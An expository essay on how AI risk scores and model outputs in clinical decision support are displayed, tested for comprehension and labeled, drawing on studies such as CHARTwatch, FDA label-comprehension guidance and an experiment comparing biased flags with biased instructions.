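# When helping people understand an AI's output becomes steering what they conclude

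## What it means to interpret an AI's output, and what can go wrong

Decision support software informs a person's decision but leaves the final choice to them. Examples include a fracture-risk calculator in a clinic and a tool that ranks job applications for a hiring manager. The output may be a number, a coloured flag, a recommendation or a paragraph of explanation, and people often misinterpret it. Designers therefore test their displays on users and change the wording, colours and numbers until fewer users make mistakes. But someone must first decide what counts as a mistake, and a display that stops people misunderstanding a figure may also determine what they do about it.

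In an invented example, a screen on a hospital ward displays "0.18" beside a patient's name. The figure is a model's estimate of the risk that the patient will deteriorate, meaning die or need transfer to intensive care, within two days. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar real system, CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced on its general medicine ward in 2020. Every hour, CHARTwatch collects each patient's laboratory results and vital signs, computes a score and sorts the patient into a high, medium or low risk group. When a patient enters the high group, it sends an alert to the doctors' and charge nurse's phones.

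### From output to action

Several steps lie between the number and anything happening to the patient.

1. Output: the screen displays 0.18.
2. Reading: a nurse takes the figure to mean that 18 of 100 such patients deteriorate within two days.
3. Conclusion: the nurse combines this reading with other knowledge, and with a sense of what matters most, and judges that the patient needs a doctor tonight.
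4. Action: the nurse calls the doctor.

The output itself may be wrong. The usual standard for a probability is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. Of all the patients for whom the screen displayed 0.18, about 18% should have gone on to deteriorate. A model can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If every figure from a calibrated model were halved, the patients would stay in the same order, but those shown 0.18 would have a real risk of 0.36. Ranking can also be less accurate than reported. In *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) tested the Epic End of Life Care Index, a commercial score for the risk of death within a year, on patients with metastatic cancer. They measured how often the score places a randomly chosen patient who died above a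 randomly chosen patient who survived, where chance gives 0.5. The vendor had reported 0.86 for cancer patients, and Gensheimer and colleagues found 0.73.

A user may misunderstand what a number refers to even when the number is sound. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, attribute much of this confusion to missing reference classes, the groups that percentages describe. Their example is a doctor who warns of a 30 to 50% chance of sexual problems on the antidepressant fluoxetine. The doctor means 30 to 50% of patients who take the drug, but some patients may think the percentage refers to their own sexual encounters.

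People can make a worse mistake with scores that only look like percentages. The Epic Deterioration Index, which hospitals use for much the same purpose as CHARTwatch, runs from 0 to 100. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied its use at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 triggered an alert. In the hospital's validation study, only about 20% of the patients above that threshold went on to need escalated care, so a nurse who reads 65 as 65% overstates the danger about threefold. The End of Life Care Index can be misread in the same way, and its maker warns that the score is not a calibrated probability. The risk in its "high risk" band, which starts at 45, also varies between groups of patients. In the vendor's general population, 25% of the people in that band died within a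 year, compared with 38% of those in the band among the cancer patients whom Gensheimer and colleagues followed.

People can understand an AI's output correctly and still reach a bad conclusion. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed 15 nurses and doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that use a deterioration score. A nurse educator described colleagues who saw a warning that suggested sepsis, fixated on sepsis, and overlooked something unrelated and more obvious. They had understood the warning well enough but stopped looking too early.

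The typical error at the last step is to trust the score over a sound judgement. Several nurses in the same interviews had watched staff who believed a patient was getting worse do nothing because the score had not crossed the threshold for a response. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. The interviews show that even people trained to know better make this error, though fifteen interviews are too few to show how common it is, and the nurses were describing other nurses.

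### Accuracy, understanding and agreement

A designer who wants to know whether a display works can check whether the number is accurate, whether users read it correctly, or whether users conclude and do what the designer thinks is right. The CHARTwatch team addressed all three. For accuracy, they set the alert threshold so that 40% of alerted patients would be true cases (death, intensive care, or a move to palliative care or a closer-observation unit), and in the first 19 months of use the share was 27%. For understanding, they trained the ward's nurses and doctors in what the risk groups and alerts meant. For agreement, they counted how often staff responded to an alert by measuring vital signs as frequently as the hospital's protocol required. The weekly average rose from 65% in the first months to 74% about a year later. Pou-Prom and colleagues list the meaning of alerts and the expected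 clinical response as parts of the same training.

These checks can give different results. At Stanford, the alert came with instructions for the nurse and physician to confer, work through a checklist and consider preventive steps. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just above 65 with those whose highest score was just below it, and estimated that the intervention cut escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1), and they found no significant change in deaths. They note that they evaluated the model, alert and joint routine as a package, not the score alone. If the benefit is real, it could have come about without any nurse knowing what 65 meant, so it is not evidence that staff understood the score.

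The reverse case causes more trouble because disagreement can be mistaken for misunderstanding. Suppose we ask the nurse three questions about the 0.18: how many of 100 such patients will deteriorate, whether this patient is at high risk, and whether the nurse would call the doctor. The model's output determines the answer to the first question, which is 18. The third is about what to do. The second sounds like a question about the number, but the number doesn't determine its answer.

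Two reviews of research on risk communication separate understanding a probability from reacting to it. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on whether people can find a probability in a display, remember it, compute with it, or put it in the right category, such as "elevated". It counts categorization as a test only where the display supplies the category boundaries. The same team's companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), covers how large a probability seems, how much it worries people and what they do next. The separation is sensible because a nurse can be wrong about the hospital's threshold for "high", but it is much harder to say what would make the nurse wrong to feel that 18% is a lot.

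Work aimed at improving care does not always distinguish misunderstanding a risk figure from disagreeing about how serious the risk is. Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, rightly argues that fracture risk calculators give patients a percentage with almost no interpretation. But Nguyen also reports that patients with a calculated risk of 20% or more often perceive it as low or intermediate, and describes them as underestimating their risk. Some of them surely did misread the figure, though a patient who knows that 20 of 100 similar people will have a fracture, and calls that low, understands the figure and disagrees with the experts about how high a 20% risk is. Nguyen then cites a study in which patients who saw their own expected benefit from treatment accepted treatment more often, and takes this to support the view that such context improves decisions. More acceptance means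 better decisions only if accepting was the right decision for those patients.

The central question is when checking that users have understood an output becomes checking that they have reached the conclusion the designer wanted. A hospital may have excellent reasons to want a particular conclusion, since a patient's life can depend on it. Designers need to defend those reasons as reasons for the conclusion, but they never have to if they count reaching it as part of understanding the output.

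### Interpretive autonomy

Here, a user risks losing interpretive autonomy, the ability to weigh an output and reach a conclusion by their own reasoning and values. The notion builds on *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), which studies autonomy within a particular domain of skill, such as a doctor's autonomy in making diagnoses, rather than autonomy over a whole life. It divides this autonomy into skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the domain, and the forming of domain-relevant values that are genuinely one's own.

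Helping people read an output usually serves them because it makes them more competent to use it. A nurse who takes 0.18 to mean 0.18% is not exercising independent judgement worth protecting. Buijsman and colleagues are most concerned with a less obvious skill, knowing when to rely on a tool and when to doubt it. Radiologists can see when a patient fails to hold their breath throughout an MRI scan, and they pause the scan because they know the images will be inaccurate. AI systems seldom give a comparable sign that they are failing. One remedy is to supply what philosophers call defeaters, pieces of information that give a user grounds for doubt. For example, the screen might note that a patient is unlike those in the model's training data. NarxCare, which estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted, draws on the patient's record of medication purchases, which can include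 painkillers for a pet. A note marking the veterinary prescriptions would let the doctor discount them. Such additions give users more information to reason with and leave the conclusion open, but Buijsman and colleagues admit that evidence that they work in practice is still lacking.

The other half of their account concerns values. Two nurses may agree that 18 of 100 such patients deteriorate and still disagree about whether to call the doctor, because one gives more weight to a missed emergency and the other to the harm of needless treatment. A display that makes this trade-off without showing it takes over part of the nurse's job. Buijsman and colleagues worry most about such influence slowly changing people's values. They propose, as a minimal condition, that a change in someone's values can count as that person's own only if the person could in principle become aware of it.

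In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with a language model biased for or against it. Their own opinions moved towards the model's, and only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought (30% when it did not). In work by Vicente and Matute, participants sorted medical images with a biased assistant and kept making its errors when they later worked without it. This second finding concerns mistakes more than values. Neither experiment followed people for long, so the claim that such shifts accumulate over years of use is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

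Not every loss of autonomy matters. Buijsman and colleagues point out that few people regret that calculators weakened their mental arithmetic. A user may also reasonably prefer a ready conclusion. In Blythe and colleagues' Brisbane interviews, doctors wanted probabilities, whereas nurses cared more about recommendations on how to respond. But the most common complaint, made by every experienced nurse interviewed, was that hospitals were training nurses to react to outputs when they should be thinking about causes. Giving users what they ask for may therefore not preserve their judgement.

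The issue extends well beyond hospitals. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, observe that millions of people now use language models to help interpret the world. When they do, the software supplies an interpretation along with the information.

### Why a bare number is not neutral

A designer who displays 0.18 and adds nothing can still steer people, because the figure has to appear in some format and formats differ in their effects. Ancker and colleagues find strong evidence that a probability written as "1 in X" seems larger and more worrying than the same probability written as a percentage or a rate per 100. Sixteen findings showed the effect and six did not. "About 1 in 6" will therefore tend to alarm people more than "18%", although it stands for a slightly smaller risk. Switching between "18%" and "18 in 100" appears to make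 no difference to how large the risk seems. The experiments tested patients and other lay people, not ward nurses, and the evidence about perceptions is far stronger than the evidence about behaviour.

Leaving out the explanation also has effects, often foreseeable ones. A probability of 0.18 looks small to someone who doesn't know the usual risk. According to *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, only 3 to 5% of patients hospitalized outside intensive care die or are transferred to it. A patient with a probability of 0.18 over two days therefore faces roughly four to six times the usual risk, or more, since the usual figure is not limited to two days. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* describes the same tendency outside the ward, with many participants giving their personal risk figures little weight and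 seeing the risk as less severe than medical experts did.

A designer can't avoid shaping people's impressions by leaving out the numbers. In the experiment reported in *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women who received no probabilities rated the risk of a hormone treatment higher than women who saw the probabilities in a picture. The format had no significant effect on which treatment they said they would choose, so the finding is about impressions, not decisions.

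A designer can use this knowledge to nudge people, which means changing how options are presented in a way that predictably alters behaviour, without removing any option or changing the incentives much. Putting "call the doctor" at the top of the nurse's menu would be a nudge. A nudge can also aim to change what someone believes, as when a designer picks "about 1 in 6" because it worries people more. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges of this kind bypass a person's reasoning.

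Epistemic paternalism is interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe. A hospital would be practising it if it hid the probability of 0.18 from its nurses because they would misjudge it, and showed them only the word "high". CHARTwatch also alerts staff with a category instead of a probability, but its designers asked clinicians how many false alarms they would tolerate and considered the answer when setting the threshold for the high-risk group. Both hospitals could display the same word, but in Toronto some of the people who had to act on it had a say in what it meant.

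## Comprehension tests and who decides the correct reading

Designers can run a comprehension test to check whether users understand an output as the designers intended. Makers of medicines and medical devices have done this for years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes detailed advice on it. The method would work equally well for a risk score or a paragraph from a language model. But someone has to specify the correct reading before anyone can score the answers.

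### How a comprehension test works

The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) covers medicines that people buy without a professional to explain the label. Its procedure has five steps when applied to the invented ward screen that displays 0.18.

1. State the messages. Before any testing, the designers list what users need to understand and pick out the messages that matter most for safety. Here the main one might be that 18 of 100 such patients deteriorate within two days.
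2. Write the questions. Each question targets a single message, and the designers fix the correct answers in advance.
3. Set a pass mark. For each main message, the designers choose the share of users who must understand it.
4. Test users. The participants should resemble the people who will use the display, including those who read poorly.
5. Revise. The designers find out why people answered wrongly, change the display and test again.

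The FDA lets the developer set the pass mark, but advises basing it on the message's clinical importance. It also wants the lower end of the result's 95% confidence interval to be above the pass mark, to allow for sampling error. If the pass mark is 80% and 250 of 300 nurses answer correctly, the score is 83%, but the lower end of the interval is about 79%, so the display fails. With 258 correct answers, the lower end is about 82% and the display passes.

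Much of the FDA's advice on writing questions concerns people who give the right answer without understanding the label. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so interviewers should also ask for the reason. If "talk to a doctor" is among the choices, people who don't know the answer may pick it because it sounds responsible. The FDA also advises against asking participants what they intend to do, and warns that comprehension results do not predict behaviour, which has to be studied separately.

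Manufacturers usually test whether people can use a medical device by watching them use it in a realistic simulation. Watching can't always reveal what someone has understood, so the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) adds "knowledge tasks", in which testers ask participants open-ended, neutrally worded questions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user group, and asks manufacturers to trace the cause of every error instead of reporting a percentage. Fifteen people are enough to expose many design faults but too few to estimate how many users understand a display. An error that one user in ten makes has about a 21% chance of never appearing among 15 users (0.9^15).

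In both procedures the developer chooses the right answers. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two FDA staff members, shows the table in which manufacturers list "predicted wrong actions", the harm each could cause and the test that will check for it. The 2016 guidance likewise defines a "use error" partly as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected.

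That definition also requires the result to differ from what the user expected, which protects the user. A nurse who understands the 0.18, decides to wait and sees the patient stay stable has made no use error, whatever the manufacturer expected the nurse to do. But if the patient deteriorates, the same reasonable decision may look like an error. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, and its changes included updated definitions. Its expectations for validation testing are essentially the same, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) by Emergo by UL, a consultancy.

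Developers also decide which messages to test, and this matters even if every question is fair. Suppose the ward's designers test whether nurses know that 18 of 100 such patients deteriorate, but never whether they know that the model performs poorly on patients who have just had surgery. Each round of revision will then give more of the screen to the risk figure, and the warning about surgical patients may shrink or disappear without affecting the pass rate.

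### Validating a reading and validating a use

Specialists in educational testing have argued for decades about what makes an interpretation of a score correct. Most now share the view in Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test that produced it. The same score can support one interpretation but not another. For example, an Epic Deterioration Index of 65 can support a ranking of patients, but not the conclusion that a patient's risk is 65%.

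A designer needs evidence for each conclusion that users are meant to draw from an output, and stronger conclusions need more evidence. To claim that one patient is at greater risk than another, a hospital needs evidence that the model ranks patients well. To claim that 18 of 100 patients with a score of 0.18 will deteriorate, it also needs evidence that the model is calibrated. To claim that nurses should call the doctor at that score, it needs to know what calling the doctor achieves, which evidence about the model can't show.

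Testing specialists disagree about whether this last claim concerns validity. Messick thought it did, and held that the implications for action must also be valid. US professional testing standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests". In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) defends this definition, which treats interpretation and use as "one idea".

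Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, calls it a fatal flaw to combine the question of what a score means with the question of whether to use it for some purpose. The two are separate, and strong evidence on one does not make up for weak evidence on the other. Evidence that a school's biology test covers the biology curriculum supports reading a high score as knowledge of biology, but it doesn't show that the school should withhold diplomas from students who fail. Cizek borrows a medical example from the testing specialist William Mehrens, who separates the question of whether a raised PSA level in a man's blood accurately indicates prostate cancer from the consequences of treating him.

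The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Messick wrote in the abstract of *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979) that scientific evidence can answer whether a test measures what people take it to measure, but that whether the test should be used is an ethical question. He wanted "validity" to cover both questions, whereas Cizek wants a separate term for each. The unified view has some merit, since purposes shape outputs from the start. Someone chose a two-day window for the ward score because two days leaves enough time to act. For comprehension tests, though, it is safer to separate the questions, as Cizek does. A hospital that reports "90% of nurses understood the score" should be able to say whether the nurses knew what 0.18 meant or agreed about what to do.

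Messick also names the problem with a test that mixes the two: construct-irrelevant variance, or variation in scores that comes from something other than the quality the test is supposed to measure. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose partly measures reading ability. The FDA addresses the same problem when it suggests that a trained interviewer may help participants with low literacy, who might understand the label but not the questionnaire. If a comprehension test for nurses includes the question "Would you call the doctor?", some of the variation in scores will come from differences in what the nurses value, and the hospital will record it as variation in understanding.

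Behaviour can still be a useful clue. Cizek describes an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. The men failed more often because they were cramped, so the test of packing speed was partly measuring arm length. Similarly, if nurses rarely call a doctor when the figure is 0.18, the hospital has a reason to check how they read it, though they may be reading it correctly.

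### Three kinds of test question

The questions in a comprehension test fall into three kinds.

- A reading question is about what the output states. "Of 100 such patients, about how many will deteriorate within two days?" The answer is 18, because that is what the model's figure means.
- An inference question is about what follows from the output together with other stated facts. "If the ward had 50 such patients, about how many would you expect to deteriorate?" The answer is nine.
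- An action question is about what to do. "Should the nurse call the doctor now?"

The wording of a comprehension question does not always show whether it asks what is on the label or what someone should do. One of the FDA's sample questions describes Sally, who is pregnant and wants to take Drug X, and asks whether that is okay "according to the label". The quoted words make this a question about what is on the label, although it sounds like one about what Sally should do. Another asks what Joe should do about a rash he developed after starting the drug. It has a correct answer only because the label includes an instruction for that situation. Whoever wrote the instruction had already weighed the risks for people like Joe, so a correct answer shows only that participants found the instruction.

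"Is this patient at high risk?" becomes an inference question once the hospital has defined high risk as, say, anything above 0.15.

Action questions are different because even a perfect reading and flawless arithmetic leave them open. Let p be the probability that the patient needs treatment, which on the ward means the probability of deterioration. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who needs it, and H the harm of treating one who does not, both compared with waiting. If the nurse acts, there is a probability p of gaining B and a probability 1 − p of incurring H. The expected value of acting is

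pB − (1 − p)H.

Waiting counts as zero, so acting is better when pB > (1 − p)H. Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than waiting. It depends only on how H compares with B, and the model's output contains neither.

Suppose two nurses both know that 0.18 means 18 in 100. The first thinks that treating a patient in need does nine times as much good as needless treatment does harm, so H = 1, B = 9 and the threshold for acting is 1/10, or 0.10. The second is more worried about needless treatment and puts the benefit at three times the harm, which gives a threshold of 1/4, or 0.25. At a risk of 0.18, the first nurse should act (the expected value is 1.62 − 0.82 = 0.80) and the second should wait (0.54 − 0.82 = −0.28). A test that marks "call the doctor" as correct fails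 the second nurse for having different values. It also fails everyone else who puts the benefit at less than about 4.6 times the harm, the ratio (0.82/0.18) at which a risk of 0.18 breaks even.

The derivation is simplified, and it doesn't make all answers to an action question equally good. H and B depend partly on facts, such as how often early treatment works, and a nurse can be wrong about those. A nurse who has seen the patient may also have good reason to think the risk is higher or lower than 0.18. At extreme probabilities, people with very different values will agree. At a risk of 0.95, waiting makes sense only for someone who thinks needless treatment does at least 19 times as much harm as needed treatment does good.

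The nurse isn't always the right person to set the threshold, either. The patient's values may matter more, and a hospital is entitled to have a protocol. "Does the protocol require a call at 0.18?" is a good inference question, as long as nobody claims that a nurse who knows the protocol but doubts it has misunderstood the score.

The distinction between reading a number correctly and deciding what to do about it matters most when designers revise the display. Suppose all 300 nurses in a test read 0.18 correctly, but only 60% have a threshold for calling the doctor below that number. If the designers count "call the doctor" as the right answer and want 80% of nurses to give it, the display fails the test. Since no nurse misread the number, the designers can reach the target only by changing what nurses conclude, for instance by replacing the number with a red "HIGH", which has a threshold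 built in. Each round of testing will then seem to show better comprehension.

Designers can test decisions more fairly by first asking nurses how high a risk would have to be before they called a doctor, and then asking whether they would call for this patient. A nurse who says "above 10%", sees 0.18 and decides to wait has either misread the figure or taken something else into account, and a follow-up question will show which. Designers can also state that the hospital uses a threshold of 0.10 and ask what that implies for this patient. Either way, they can mark the answer without judging the nurse's priorities.

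### When readers disagree about a text

The correct answer to a reading question is easy to determine when the output is a calibrated probability. But language models produce paragraphs, which may not have one correct reading that everyone would accept. Nias, Aryal and colleagues, in *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, collected 240 language-model responses to prompts about decisions, many of them naval, such as whether to engage or withdraw on meeting another ship. Between three and five people rated each response from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They were asked to consider how a decision-maker would probably interpret the response as well as whether its facts were correct.

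The raters agreed very little. Nias and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and with weighted kappa, a similar measure for pairs of raters.

| Quality rated | Alpha, all raters | Average kappa, pairs of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Supports understanding | 0.10 | 0.00 |
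| Shows sources and assumptions | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Worth following up | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Plausible | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Supports action | 0.23 | 0.76 |

Nias and colleagues argue that agreement was low because the responses were ambiguous, not because the measurement failed. Their main evidence is that raters agreed more on qualities they could see directly, such as whether a response proposes clear steps, than on unstated reasoning or assumptions. If they are right, users are likely to interpret responses differently where agreement among raters was low.

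That is possible, but the figures are at least as consistent with a weak instrument. Even the best alpha, 0.23, is low. Alpha and kappa also conflict badly on whether a response communicates uncertainty, the quality with the lowest alpha of the six and the second-highest kappa. Real ambiguity should lower both. A more likely cause is the uneven design, since Nias and colleagues calculated kappa only for pairs of raters who had scored at least five of the same responses, and the number of shared responses varied widely between pairs. They acknowledge that this limits what can be concluded from the reliability figures. They also used a single question for each quality, and raters who agreed about a response may still have given it different scores.

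Further checks could separate the two explanations. If the scale is at fault, clearer definitions and some practice should help the raters agree. If the ambiguity is real, each rater should give much the same score the second time but still disagree with the others. Nias and colleagues had raters score some responses twice, but they do not report how well the two sets of scores matched.

Even a reliable version of these ratings would not show whether a response has several readings, because the raters scored qualities of the responses and never stated what they took them to mean. Two officers could agree that a response recommends withdrawal and disagree about how plausible it is. Researchers would have to ask people to put the text in their own words and compare the results. The study does give designers a reason to test users directly rather than rely on an expert's impression that a text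 is clear, since pairs of raters agreed no better than chance on whether a response supports understanding.

A text with several possible readings doesn't necessarily give its users more freedom. An officer who takes "consider withdrawing" as an order, when the model's other outputs use the phrase for a weak suggestion, has not exercised independent judgement. The wording is vague and somebody should fix it. Interpretive autonomy requires room to disagree about the conclusion, and people can use that room better when they understand what the output means.

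### The case for correcting misreadings

Many misreadings are simply errors, which gives designers a strong reply to the worry that comprehension tests impose a view on users. In another of the FDA's sample questions, Jennifer's son is 8 years old and weighs 52 pounds, and participants have to work out from the label how many teaspoons of a drug to give him. Marking a wrong dose as an error doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy. The FDA also insists that tests include people with low literacy, which serves their autonomy because they can't weigh a warning they don't understand.

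The threshold formula shows why correcting such an error helps users act on their own values. A nurse who would call a doctor at any risk above 10%, but reads 0.18 as 0.18% rather than 18%, will wait when, by their own threshold, they should call. A nurse with a threshold of 25% who reads an Epic score of 65 as a 65% risk will make the opposite mistake and call, although the true figure for patients above that score at Stanford was about 20%. Correcting the two misreadings leads the first nurse to call and the second to wait, whereas a display designed to produce more calls would push both toward calling.

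## Risk labels, flags and recommendations

The ward screen could present the same risk of 0.18 in several ways. Each wording below leaves the nurse slightly less to judge than the one above it.

| On the screen | What it adds | What someone had to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| "18 of 100 such patients deteriorate within two days" | A frequency | What counts as deterioration, and over what period |
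| "18 of 100, against an average of 4" | A comparison | Which group to compare the patient with |
| "High risk" | A category | Where "high" begins |
| A red flag beside the name | A claim on the nurse's attention | Which patients deserve attention first |
| "Call the doctor" | An action | How to weigh the benefit of acting against the harm |

An output is descriptive if it states a fact or a risk without naming an action, and prescriptive if it names the action the user should take, such as "Call the doctor." A red flag on a patient's record is descriptive in form, but a hospital that flags every patient whose predicted risk is above 0.15 has already decided who deserves extra attention. The nurse sees the flag but not that decision.

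Outputs lower in the table also carry less information, since risks of 0.16 and 0.95 produce the same flag. To use the flag as evidence, a nurse would need to know how often it appears for patients who deteriorate and for patients who don't. If those rates were 60% and 6%, the flag would multiply the odds of deterioration by ten, and a patient whose risk was 4% before the flag would now have a risk of about 29%. Few users know these rates. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which a threshold turned a model's probability into a verdict of "Over 21" or "Under 21", and concludes that people who get this kind of advice from an opaque algorithm may not treat it as evidence of a known strength.

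### Why people want labels

People often can't tell whether an unfamiliar number is good or bad. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021), in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, note that this can happen to any patient in an unfamiliar situation, even one who is comfortable with numbers. In the four experiments of *Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009), adding boundary lines and evaluative labels to graphs of hospital quality helped people make more use of the quality figures they already had. Among people who were weaker with numbers, it also reduced the influence of their mood, which had nothing to do with the hospitals.

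Many people also label a number themselves if nobody does it for them. *How do women at increased breast cancer risk perceive and decide*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, found that most women described their risk in categories such as "high risk" or "no higher than anyone else", and that these categories were generally realistic. A designer who labels a risk "high" may therefore only be saving users a step, but the label also replaces the users' own boundary for "high" with the designer's.

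The two boundaries can be far apart. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites a scale recommended by one health authority, on which any medical risk above 1% is "high". It also cites a study in which students and doctors took "high risk" to mean about 40 to 50%. The ward patient's 18% is eighteen times the official boundary but less than half of what those doctors would have understood by the word. Official terms for side effects have the same problem. In European drug leaflets, "common" means from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports that among 120 patients taking statins, the average estimate was 34.2% for the word and 8.1% for the equivalent numbers. A label can therefore make readers' estimates less accurate, as well as applying somebody else's threshold.

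It can also be unclear what kind of judgement a label expresses. *“R” you getting this?*, a paper on how the public understands infection figures, separates labels for the size of a risk ("this is a low risk") from labels for whether the news is good. "High risk" on a ward screen looks like a label for size, but most nurses will reasonably take it to mean that the news is bad.

Telling people how their risk compares with the average can influence their treatment choices, even though a comparison seems safer than a label because it only adds another fact. Bonner and colleagues describe a study in which people told that their breast cancer risk was above average were more inclined to choose risk-reducing treatment than people told that theirs was below average, although the two groups had equivalent risks. This difference is hard to justify by the threshold formula, which uses the patient's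 own probability and not the average. An average does help a nurse who has time for only one patient decide whom to see first. But averages don't reliably change how large a risk seems. Ancker and colleagues found 15 results on the question, and about half showed no effect.

### The same risk under different labels

The clearest experiment on labels concerns prenatal screening. In *Does labeling prenatal screening test results as negative or positive*, Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and colleagues (2007) asked 1,688 women to imagine being pregnant. Half were told the fetus had a high risk of a chromosomal problem (12.5 in 1,000), and half were told the risk was low (2 in 1,000). All were then told that a screening test had put the risk at 5 in 1,000. Some women saw only this number, and others also saw a label. The label was "positive" or "abnormal" if the risk had risen from 2, and "negative"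 or "normal" if it had fallen from 12.5. The women then rated their interest in amniocentesis, which would show whether the fetus had a chromosomal problem but might cause a miscarriage.

Among women who saw only the number, 51% of one group and 47% of the other were interested, so the starting risk made no significant difference. *Adding Qualitative Labels to Test Results Can Create Diagnostic Momentum* (Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2006) reports that 58% were interested when the result was labeled "positive", 56% when it was labeled "abnormal", and 37% when it was labeled either "negative" or "normal". Compared with the number alone, the reassuring labels lowered interest by at least ten percentage points and the alarming ones raised it by at least five.

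None of the labels was false. "Positive" correctly indicated that the risk had gone up, but the choice between amniocentesis and waiting depends on the current risk, which was the same for everyone. A comprehension test could easily miss the problem, because a woman might answer "5 in 1,000" correctly and still base her decision on the label.

The women were imagining a pregnancy, and Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence on interpretive labels as weak, largely because it rests on this one experiment. Labels can also have no effect. In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, participants learned that their risk of disease was "elevated", "slightly elevated" or "not elevated", and many couldn't recall which. They relied on what they already believed about their health. The prenatal label may have had more effect because it came with a decision,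 while "slightly elevated" gave people nothing in particular to do.

Designers can also show users where a threshold lies. A harm anchor, for example, marks the level on a laboratory result's scale where harm becomes a real concern. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* reports two studies in which harm anchors substantially reduced the number of people who wanted to contact a doctor about a nearly normal result. Someone still has to choose where the mark goes, but patients can see how far their result is from it, which the word "abnormal" would not show them.

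### Flags and instructions in an emergency

The experiment that most directly compares a flag with an instruction is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-2, a now-obsolete language model from 2019. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts in 2021. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Each summary randomly varied in whether it described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

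One group had no AI advice. The other four received advice from GPT-2, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create the bias. The advice came either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). In the flag groups, the absence of a flag meant medical help.

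Adam and colleagues report odds ratios. If a clinician had a 25% chance of calling the police for a white man, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean a chance of about 34% for an African-American man in the same situation. Without AI advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated African-American and white men significantly differently. The table gives the odds ratios for the four groups that received advice, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

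| Odds ratio for calling the police | Instruction, unbiased | Instruction, biased | Flag, unbiased | Flag, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American man | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim man | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American man | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim man | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Clinicians: model suggested police | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
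| Non-experts: model suggested police | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Biased instructions led otherwise fair people to act unfairly, even those with clinical training. Biased flags produced no significant disparity. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave people enough room to use their own judgement.

That conclusion needs some care, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that, among clinicians, the gap between 1.54 and 1.12 for African-American men could easily be chance (p is about 0.25), while the gap for Muslim men probably isn't (p is about 0.03). The bottom two rows are stronger evidence that the form of the advice matters. Clinicians followed biased instructions but ignored biased flags, and the difference between 2.82 and 0.87 is very unlikely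 to be chance.

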